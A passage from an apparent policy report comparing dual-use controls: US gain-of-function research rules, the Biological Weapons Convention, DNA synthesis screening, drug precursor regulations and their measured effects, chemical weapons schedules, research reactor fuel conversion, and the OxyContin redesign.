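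In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the separate policies into one, with a longer list of agents and a broader definition of pandemic risk. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement and suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH carried out the order with a notice in June. According to the University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), the notice's definition covered any research that made a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible.

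| Scheme | What brought a project under it | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Expected outcome, for three kinds of virus | 21 projects halted, 10 later exempted |
| 2017 framework | Expected creation, transfer or use of an enhanced pandemic pathogen | 3 projects reviewed by early 2023 |
| 2024 policy | Longer agent list and experiment categories, or expected pandemic risk | Replacement ordered the day before it took effect |
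| 2025 order | Greater harm or transmissibility, for any agent | Dozens of NIH projects suspended, according to press reports |
| 2026 policy | Seven outcomes, for any agent | Flagged projects still paused in late November 2026 |

Only three projects were reviewed in five years, either because dangerous research is rare or because the definition was too narrow. The dozens suspended within a few months may be projects that the earlier rules had missed, or the new definition may have been too broad. The counts don't show which explanations are right, because no independent body has established how many projects were actually dangerous.

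### The prohibition of 2026

The policy now in force is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 but leaves the select agent rules in place. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that its seven outcomes resemble the Fink categories. The policy adds the revival of an extinct or eradicated agent and includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror images of natural molecules.

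Research is "dangerous" if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences for society. Federal money may not support it. Research that could only potentially have such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous research, and an agency may fund it after an independent body reviews it. Experts must think the outcome has more than a trivial chance of occurring.

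In that review, the scientist must submit a plan that changes the experiment so that it will not become dangerous research, and the reviewers must confirm that it does not meet the definition. A footnote calls for weighing the benefits of vaccines and treatments against the harm, but the policy has no procedure for approving an experiment that is dangerous but worth doing. The 2017 framework allowed such approvals. For these experiments, the policy no longer separates good uses from bad ones and rules out both.

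The new policy is broad because it covers research according to its potential consequences instead of a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A "biological agent" now includes any microbe, or part of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil materials. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (Mondaq, 2026) points out that institutions must therefore check all their life sciences research. One of the outcomes the policy covers is "altering" an agent's host range, which taken literally includes making a virus less able to infect people. Only the requirement of serious consequences for society excludes harmless cases like this, and scientists can disagree about which consequences would be serious.

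The penalties encourage scientists to report too much. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work may lose federal funding for up to five years, and reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. Flagging a harmless project requires paperwork and a review that should take about 90 days. A careful university will probably flag anything doubtful, which would fill the review body's schedule with harmless cases.

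The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) objected that the broadly defined categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, preferred investment in safer facilities and training. Such investment would address concerns about accidents, but not the concern that a published result might help an attacker. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives.

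Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and sees an advantage in reviewing uncertain cases individually, since no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. Others who share his concerns find the policy too narrow because it controls only federal money. Universities that receive such money must report dangerous research that others fund, but a wholly private laboratory is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern, so the policy mostly applies when someone proposes to make the agent.

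The new system was not yet working in late November 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, but Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* (2026) still listed NIH's guidance as awaited. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects flagged in 2025 remain paused until NIH issues the guidance and the review body exists, so some scientists have waited well over a year to learn whether their work is forbidden.

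### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents according to their purpose, so it does not have to classify experiments, but it has no inspectorate to check that purpose. Its members tried to add one in the 1990s, and by 2001 the chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft protocol. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant facilities and accepted visits to them, and any member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

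On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures would not give confidence that states were complying and would endanger biodefence secrets and commercial information. The objection about compliance reflects the difficulty of separating uses, since a vaccine plant can have much the same equipment as a weapons plant. The risk to sensitive information is the obstacle that Vaynman and Volpe predict for a widely used technology. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference broke up without agreement.

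The difficulty of separating harmful from beneficial biology was probably not the only reason the protocol failed, since the chemical treaty's members had accepted inspection of an equally dual-use industry. The chemical industry had helped to design those inspections and then supported them, whereas American drug companies feared for their trade secrets. The new Bush administration was sceptical of arms control treaties in general. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors. Other governments had objections too. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, which Western states refused to do.

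Iraq offers some evidence about what inspection can achieve. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could have needed, and they inferred the purpose from the quantity. Confronted with the discrepancy, Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. This took the inspectors four years, even though they had powers in a defeated country that no voluntary protocol would have given them.

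### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The convention also obliges each member to prevent biological weapons on its own territory. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) treats the screening of DNA orders as an effective measure of this kind. Laboratories commonly buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, so someone who knows a dangerous sequence often needs a supplier to make it. The supplier can refuse the order even if the sequence appears in a published paper that a government cannot recall.

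The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Most orders match nothing dangerous and go through without delay. Scientists who study a pathogen legitimately order parts of it, so a match is weak evidence of bad intent, and the customer check has to distinguish these scientists from attackers. Screening therefore combines a list with a judgement about the user and has some of the weaknesses of each.

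Private companies voluntarily started to develop safeguards after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 leading suppliers formed a consortium with a common protocol for screening orders, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Some companies that screened orders came to favour a legal duty to do so because competitors could save money by not screening.

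NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the stronger requirements in a national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which must check customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

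NIH grantees must use certified suppliers from 13 July 2027 for DNA and RNA and from 11 October 2027 for benchtop machines. Older NIH screening requirements apply until then. Like the research policy, the rule is tied to federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither had become law as of NTI's November account.

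The policy is also only national. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers elsewhere have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep American customers. This is plausible for large exporters but less so for suppliers that sell only locally.

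Published tests of how accurately suppliers screen orders give mixed results. In a 2023 exercise coordinated with the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, which were harmless on their own. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped them. This shows that many suppliers' checks were weak against a skilled customer, but the researchers were specialists, and an ordinary criminal might not have succeeded.

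In a study led by Microsoft scientists, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested the screening software instead of the suppliers. They used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and found that the software could not reliably recognise the new versions. After the makers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the versions rated most likely to work by computer prediction. The researchers did not make the proteins to check those predictions.

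Partly because of such results, regulators want screening to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) noted in early October that an earlier federal standard was about to make this change, although the promised guidance had not appeared. A sequence's function is a better indicator of harm than its resemblance to a known pathogen, but it is much harder to determine.

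*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to face little cost or delay. It also wants enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax. That secrecy is sensible, but it will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether suppliers have met the other targets.

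Even perfect screening would leave gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without having it synthesised from scratch, and that the new policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. She supports screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics, and they do not require anyone to tell good research from bad.

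## Measured effects of controls on drug precursors

Governments also restrict chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and researchers can measure the effects of these restrictions more easily than those of a weapons treaty. Each rule took effect on a known date, often in one state or country but not its neighbours. Hospitals, police laboratories and undercover drug buyers kept recording data on the drug market throughout, so researchers have monthly figures from before and after each rule.

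### Licences, records and notice before export

Most national controls on drug precursors follow Article 12 of a 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking. The convention has 191 member states as well as the European Union, according to *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a report by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB). The board's 13 members serve independently of their governments and monitor how the UN drug conventions work. The convention lists the controlled chemicals in two tables. Table I, which has the stricter rules on exports, includes ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both ingredients of cold medicines, and acetic anhydride, an industrial chemical that traffickers divert to make heroin. Table II consists mainly of common solvents and acids.

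Precursor controls list chemicals by name, which identifies the trade officials should watch but cannot separate lawful from criminal use, since the same pseudoephedrine can end up in a cold tablet or in methamphetamine. Companies may still make, sell and export a listed chemical, typically under a licence, if they keep records and report suspicious orders. An importing country can also ask for notice of a shipment before it leaves, which gives officials time to check whether the buyer exists and has a lawful use for the quantity ordered. Since 2006 governments have sent 30,000 to 35,000 of these notices a year through an International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) website, and the receiving authorities open about 85% of them.

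The size of an order can be a good clue to its purpose. The INCB publishes estimates of each country's annual lawful need for certain chemicals. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) recounts that Mexico began cutting its pseudoephedrine imports in 2005 after recognising that they exceeded what makers of legal products needed. UN weapons inspectors had reasoned the same way about Iraq's imports of bacterial nutrients.

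### The American rules of 1989 to 1997

Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine looked like promising targets because making them takes a complex industrial process, so relatively few plants supply the world. The United States restricted them in stages, and Cunningham and Liu (2003) studied how each stage affected methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states. They fitted a statistical model to the monthly figures, allowing for trends and seasonal patterns, and tested whether the level shifted when a rule took effect (an interrupted time series). The table shows the changes they found.

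| Rule took effect | What it added | California | Arizona | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Records and notice for wholesale trade | −35% | no estimate | no estimate |
| 1995 | Products with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | −48% | −71% | −52% |
| 1996 | Products combining ephedrine with other ingredients | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| 1997 | Pseudoephedrine products, except in small packs | −53% | −25% | −77% |

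These figures come from *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025). The 1996 rule may have failed because large producers made little use of the products it covered. Admissions fell after the 1995 and 1997 rules but began to recover after about six months and a year, respectively.

A fall in admissions might have another cause, such as a change in how hospitals recorded drug use, so Cunningham's team compared methamphetamine with other drugs in most of its later work. After the 1995 rule, methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 51%, while arrests for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change. A general change in policing would probably have affected arrests for all four drugs.

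Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the same year but started from a different event, the closure of a supplier that had been diverting precursors to illegal laboratories. In California the price of methamphetamine roughly tripled and its purity fell from about 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and the share of arrested people testing positive by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine also halved, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to normal within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests took about 18 months to get close to their earlier levels.

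The two teams almost certainly measured the same disruption. Cunningham's team credited the 1995 rule with a fall of 68 percentage points in purity, against 70 points in the study of the closure, and the figures for admissions and arrests match almost as closely. The rule took effect in August 1995, a few months after the closure, so the closure is the more likely cause of the initial fall. For a legislator, the episode is therefore much better evidence of what enforcement against one large supplier can do than of what a new rule can do. Giommoni, who reviewed twelve studies by Cunningham's team, praised the work but criticized its premature assumptions about timing and its disregard of other explanations for sudden changes in the market.

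Temporary effects can still be worth having. If admissions fall by half and then recover steadily over 18 months, the disruption prevents as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. Giommoni and colleagues also found no evidence that users switched to other drugs.

Their review covers 26 studies of 37 interventions, 14 of which they judged effective. Those 14 were both closures of suppliers (one in 1995, the other in Mexico in 2007), five of the ten rules on wholesale trade, and seven of the 25 rules on retail sales. The tally needs some caution because it counts the 1995 rule and the 1995 closure as separate successes, and because James Cunningham's team produced nearly half of the studies. None of the studies examined in any depth how strictly officials enforced the rules, so a rule that looks ineffective may have gone unenforced.

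### Limits on buying cold medicine

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, and federal limits followed in 2006. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. This design is stronger than tracking a single data series over time, because a national change in the drug market would affect both groups.

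The number of laboratories that police discovered was falling across the country before most of the laws existed, and by 2007 it was less than half its earlier level. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted the whole fall as an effect of the laws. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (working paper 2013, journal version 2014), Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg attributed a 36% reduction to them. The true figure may be a little higher, because some police forces used the new sales records to find laboratories, which would have raised the number discovered.

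Most of the reduction was in small and medium-sized laboratories, so production capacity fell by about 26%, less than the number of laboratories did. The effect on methamphetamine users seems to have been small. The price changed by less than $3 from an average of $49 a gram, and purity either stayed the same or rose slightly. Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, or in arrests. They attribute this to users buying methamphetamine from outside their state, much of it from Mexico.

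Mississippi went further in 2010 by requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a statistical stand-in built from other states. Police seized 77% fewer laboratories, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. Nationally, the fall in laboratory incidents partly reversed because people found ways around the purchase limits, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access*.

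Fewer home laboratories is a benefit, since they catch fire and leave toxic waste, but the controls also burden people who want medicine for a blocked nose. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes the federal law, which requires buyers to show identification, ask for the medicine at the counter and buy no more than 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month. A prescription rule can add the cost of a doctor's appointment. The Australian study *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* notes that some manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which works less well as a decongestant. Because the retail limits did little to reduce drug use, the case for them depends mostly on how much damage the laboratories did to their neighbours.

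### Why the effects fade

Producers who lose a source of precursors can look for another supplier, move to another country or use a chemical that no rule covers. Methamphetamine producers did all three. Each American law up to 2000 left some form of the medicines exempt, and Dobkin and colleagues write that each law led producers to switch to whatever remained unregulated. States passed the laws of 2004 to 2006 in response to that switching.

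When governments tightened controls on American precursor supplies, methamphetamine production moved to Mexico. Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose work Giommoni and colleagues summarise, estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States, but that Mexican imports offset 62 to 83% of the effect on price. They still found that prices rose by 30 to 55%, which is hard to reconcile with Dobkin and colleagues' finding of no change. Both teams concluded, though, that imports replaced much of the lost production.

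Mexico's import limits of November 2005 reduced treatment admissions there by 12%. In 2007 the authorities closed a company that they accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and admissions fell by 56%. A near-total ban in 2008 reduced them by a further 15% but had no measurable effect in the United States. As in 1995, closing a single supplier seems to have had a larger effect than general rules did.

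Results elsewhere were often worse. After Canada tightened its controls in 2003 and 2004, hospital admissions rose twice, by about a fifth each time. One proposed explanation is that large criminal organisations took over from small producers. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found a similar shift in the Czech Republic after it restricted pseudoephedrine in 2009. Arrests and poisonings did not fall, and traffickers obtained precursors from neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

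These studies measure supply and harm over months or a few years, usually in the country that made the rule or a neighboring one. A study of American hospitals can detect a shortage in California but cannot measure the harm to Mexico when production moves there. It also cannot show how many people would have used the drug ten years later, because too many other things have changed by then.

Precursor controls may disrupt the cocaine and heroin markets for longer than the methamphetamine market, according to findings by Cunningham's team. After the American wholesale rules of 1989, the price of heroin rose by 93% and its purity fell by 40%, a disruption that lasted two to five years. After a 2006 rule on sodium permanganate, an industrial chemical, the price of cocaine doubled and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by about a third. Neither showed much recovery by the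 end of the data. Dobkin and Nicosia had expected their result to be hard to repeat for these drugs. They attributed the success of 1995 to "a highly concentrated input supply market", as quoted in the blog post *It's hard to change a market*, and thought that cocaine and heroin had less centralised supplies.

Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine recovers faster because its producers can change chemicals and locations more easily. They also say that findings this large need confirmation from other countries. All cocaine comes from South America, so a shortage of a chemical used to make it should have raised prices in Europe as well. The Mexican government's military campaign against drug gangs could also explain the American figures, because it began in December 2006, the same month the rule took effect. Until someone tests the cocaine result in other countries, it is a weaker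 basis for policy than its size suggests.

### Fentanyl and the growing list

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that can kill in doses of a few milligrams. In 2017, governments on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add two fentanyl precursors to the convention's tables. They added three more in 2022 and two in 2024, as producers turned to chemicals that were still unlisted. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to nearly 75,000 in 2023.

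That rise does not prove that the listings failed, because nobody knows how many people would have died without them. Giommoni and colleagues found no study of fentanyl precursors that met their standards. Deaths fell steeply in 2024, and a shortage of precursors is one of several proposed explanations.

Listing a chemical does at least allow officials to stop a shipment. In 2025 the notification system helped prevent the diversion of three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, listed only about a year earlier. According to a UN news report, the shipment could have produced between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. The figure assumes that traffickers would have converted and sold all of it, and they may since have found another supplier, so it is a better measure of the amount seized than of lives saved.

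Regulators who add chemicals to the tables one at a time are always behind traffickers. Some of the newer chemicals are "designer precursors", which chemists created to avoid the tables and which have no known lawful use. In 2024 the commission therefore listed two whole groups of closely related chemicals, 16 in all, that producers use to make amphetamine, methamphetamine and ecstasy. Listing a whole group can control some chemicals before traffickers start using them.

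Listing whole families of chemicals could restrict lawful chemistry, but listing these two groups probably restricts very little of it, because INCB classes all 16 chemicals as having no known legitimate use. Traffickers invented these chemicals to escape the list, but the chemicals are much easier to separate from lawful trade than pseudoephedrine is. The commission named each chemical in the groups, so a company can check its catalogue against the list, but related chemicals that are not named remain uncontrolled.

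The same approach would be riskier for fentanyl. INCB classes only one of the seven listed fentanyl precursors as having no known lawful use. Some of the others are building blocks that chemists also use for ordinary medicines, and a family definition covering all related compounds would include many more such chemicals. Lawful users could still buy a listed chemical, but they would need licences and paperwork, and small laboratories' suppliers might stop stocking it.

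INCB uses broader definitions in a watch list of unlisted chemicals that traffickers are known to use or could convert into listed ones. The list is open only to governments, according to INCB's *Supporting governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*, and it creates no legal duties. Since 2022, governments have also been able to send voluntary notices about exports of unlisted chemicals. They sent notices for about 700 of these shipments in 2024, compared with nearly 28,000 shipments of listed chemicals. A voluntary list can be broad because a mistaken entry does little harm to a lawful company, but an uncooperative government can ignore it.

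Regulators also ask sellers to know their customers. Canada's 2003 rules required sellers to verify buyers' identities, and unlicensed dealers who bought more than a set amount had to declare what they would use the chemical for. INCB gives governments and industry a list of recommended precautions for the chemicals on its watch list. A seller can notice that a new customer has no plausible use for an order even if the chemical is not controlled. However, these checks work only when sellers are honest, and the most damaging suppliers in the American and Mexican studies were companies that diverted precursors themselves.

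The European Union is extending its controls to nine more precursors from 18 September 2026, according to its drugs agency, EUDA (2026). Eight of them are used to make synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) accompanied a proposal to replace the EU's two precursor regulations with one.

### How the chemical weapons treaty treats unlisted chemicals

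The Chemical Weapons Convention also lists chemicals, but it uses its lists for fewer purposes. Its three schedules rank chemicals by their danger and by lawful industry's need for them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little peaceful use that armies have used or developed as weapons. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, which companies must declare above annual thresholds that range from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which plastics manufacturers use. Plants must declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit those that produce more than 200 tonnes.

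The quantity thresholds spare small lawful users much of the burden that a list without them would impose. The general purpose criterion covers the gaps they leave, because it applies to any quantity. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. The treaty already prohibited using it as a weapon. In 2019 member states added such agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules, which made the agents subject to declaration and inspection as well.

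The treaty's schedules also show that definitions that cover a whole family of chemicals can include lawful products. One entry in Schedule 2 is so broad that negotiators had to exempt fonofos, a farm insecticide, by name. Makers of certain flame retardants fall under the same entry and must declare what they produce. Negotiators could accept this because lawful companies faced only paperwork and an occasional inspection.

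The drug convention has a weaker rule about purpose. Under Article 13, governments are to prevent trade in materials and equipment for making illegal drugs, whether or not the tables list them, but each government chooses its own measures. Article 3 requires them to punish people who supply such materials knowing what they are for. A prosecutor can therefore sometimes act against the seller of an unlisted chemical, but must prove that the seller knew its intended use. Records and notices given before export would help to show this, but the convention requires them only for chemicals in the tables.

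A stronger purpose rule would make it easier to prosecute suppliers of newly invented precursors, but it would not help customs officers decide which of thousands of unlisted chemicals to stop. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty face the same difficulty, but they deal with governments and industrial plants at known addresses. Drug producers need much smaller, less conspicuous shipments and can buy from many private sellers, so officials depend more heavily on a list, and producers gain more by switching to unlisted chemicals.

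## What happened when civilian products were redesigned against misuse

Precursor controls restrict who can buy a chemical without changing the chemical itself. Sometimes a manufacturer can instead change the product so that it still does its lawful job but is much less useful for harm. A successful redesign separates good uses from bad ones where the original product did not, so nobody has to judge each buyer's intentions. The denatured reactor fuel in the 1946 plan was an early example, and AI developers have a similar aim when they try to build models without dangerous knowledge.

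Three measures help to compare these redesigns. The first is how much performance lawful users lose, because users who lose a lot will resist the change or find a way round it. The second is how hard the change is to undo, relative to what a misuser would gain. The third is whether substitutes are available, since people who can no longer misuse one product may turn to another that is just as harmful or worse.

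### Research reactors and denser fuel

India's nuclear test of 1974 made governments reconsider their exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for research reactors. *The Final Stretch* (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, 2021) recounts that by 1978 Washington and Moscow had both begun modest efforts to reduce HEU use abroad. The American programme also covered reactors at home, and aimed to switch them to low-enriched uranium (LEU) enriched to just below 20%.

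Research reactors produce neutrons for training, testing materials, making medical isotopes and studying the structure of matter. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) explains that highly enriched uranium (HEU) suits these reactors because it packs a lot of uranium-235 into a compact core. Replacing uranium enriched to 93% with uranium enriched to 19.75%, with no other change, would leave the core with only about a fifth as much uranium-235. To restore the original amount, the fuel maker would have to fit 4.7 times as much uranium into the same space, and in practice somewhat more, because the extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A larger core could also hold the missing uranium-235, but it would spread the neutrons over a greater volume. The conversion programme therefore became largely a search for denser fuels.

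The United States had some leverage over foreign reactor operators because it supplied many of them with fuel. A 1992 law largely limited American exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) to operators who could not yet use low-enriched uranium (LEU) and had promised to switch when a suitable fuel became available. In 2005 the United States and Russia agreed to provide LEU for reactors of their design in other countries and to take the HEU back.

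Nunez (2020), in *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors*, counted 71 reactors in nearly 40 countries that had switched to LEU and another 31 that had shut down permanently. *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that now runs the programme, gives a total of 111 since 1978, including shutdowns. The number of reactors is probably slightly lower, since NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* shows that an earlier total of 109 consisted of 104 research reactors and five medical isotope production facilities.

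About three in ten of the reactors in Nunez's count closed, so their users lost them altogether. It makes sense to count these closures as successes for security, but they are not evidence that redesign works. The National Academies say closure was never a goal of the programme but could follow when officials considered the cost of conversion or a reactor's age.

The change in how medical isotopes are produced is a clearer success. Producers of molybdenum-99, the source of the most commonly used medical isotope, once relied mainly on targets made of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The United States set out to end this worldwide by 2020, and Pomper and colleagues report that producers largely met the deadline. Hospitals could still get the isotope, and a civilian reason for trading in HEU almost disappeared.

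### The reactors that kept HEU

The hardest reactors to convert have compact cores that produce very intense neutron fluxes, and no approved LEU fuel is dense enough for them. Six are in the United States, and others include Belgium's BR2 and the reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin in France. The American programme requires that conversion not significantly affect a reactor's safety, performance or operations. According to the National Academies, this delayed the programme. In 2008 the government expected to finish by 2018, but by 2014 it expected to finish in 2035.

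The same requirement makes the programme's performance record look better. Converted reactors have lost little performance because those that would lose a lot do not convert. World Nuclear News' undated report *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* gives the IAEA's count of 72 reactors still using HEU, in many cases for scientific reasons. Nobody has yet shown that LEU can replace HEU in all of them with acceptable losses.

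Converting Kyoto University's reactor, the 111th success, took a decade. The reactor is a critical assembly, a very low-power reactor for experiments and training. Two of its three cores needed a new fuel made from an alloy of uranium and molybdenum. A South Korean institute turned the alloy into powder, and a French company pressed the powder and built a special casing. The facility stopped operating in 2021 and was still waiting for its regulator's approval to restart when NNSA announced the conversion in December 2025. The agency says that the fuel maintains the reactor's performance and that similar fuel could work in the high-performance reactors.

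Some obstacles to conversion are political. China exported small research reactors of one design to several countries. Ghana and Nigeria have converted theirs, but political problems have delayed conversion in Pakistan, Iran and Syria. South Africa keeps a large stock of HEU, which Pomper and colleagues describe as a tool of its disarmament diplomacy.

Russia is the largest exception. In 2021 it had more than half of the 80 or more reactors that still used HEU, and it had just started up the world's only new one. It helped remove HEU from countries such as Poland, Serbia and Ukraine, and the United States helped pay for the shipments, but Russia gave its own reactors low priority. It stayed away from the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, where 22 countries pledged to convert or close their HEU reactors when feasible. Pomper and colleagues blame the decline in cooperation since 2014 on both Russia's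 lack of interest and restrictions by the US Congress. Russia may also have less to gain from conversion because it has thousands of nuclear warheads. Converting its reactors cannot reassure anyone that it has no bomb, so the main benefit is preventing theft.

Conversion is very hard to reverse. To go back, an operator would need a supplier willing to sell HEU, and a thief who stole the new fuel would usually need an enrichment plant to make it weapon-grade. Removing the old fuel matters as much as supplying the new. By 2021 the American programme had removed or diluted nearly 7 tons of HEU, and 33 countries and Taiwan had none left. The National Academies prefer eliminating the material to guarding it, because security is "by definition impermanent and potentially imperfect". But a thief looking for HEU can choose the least secure site that still has it, so the benefit of a hundred conversions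 depends partly on the reactors that still use HEU.

### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, in 1996. Each pill holds a large dose and releases it over 12 hours, but people who misused the drug found that crushing the pill released the whole dose at once. In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Purdue stopped shipping the old pills on 5 August and began shipping the new ones on 9 August.

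Patients who swallowed the redesigned OxyContin pill whole got the same relief as before, and its price hardly changed. Misuse of the drug, as measured in a national survey, fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Judged only by what happened to OxyContin, the redesign was very successful, since it blocked the most dangerous forms of misuse and barely affected lawful users.

Over the same four years, American deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) tested whether the new pill was responsible. Every state received it at the same time, so they could not compare states with and without it. But any effect should have been larger in states where more people had been misusing OxyContin, and the rate of misuse ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

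Before OxyContin was redesigned in 2010, heroin deaths were no higher, and rising no faster, in states with a lot of OxyContin misuse than in other states. Afterwards they rose much faster in the states with a lot of misuse. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point drop in misuse due to the redesign led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Nationally, this would explain up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The researchers also checked whether a general crackdown on painkillers could be the cause, and found that OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths but painkiller misuse in general did not.

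Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion using monthly data. They tested statistically for the month in which each trend most likely changed, and found that oxycodone shipments stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracked showed a downward break at that time. They then divided the states into four groups by whether heroin deaths and oxycodone consumption had been above or below the median before the change. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but most in the states that had been above the median on both.

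Evans and colleagues found that the redesign led to one heroin death for each opioid death it prevented. Alpert and colleagues also found no net change in overdose deaths, but their estimates for prescription opioid deaths were imprecise, partly because those deaths had already been rising faster in the most affected states. The evidence that the redesign increased heroin deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence that this increase exactly offset the deaths it prevented.

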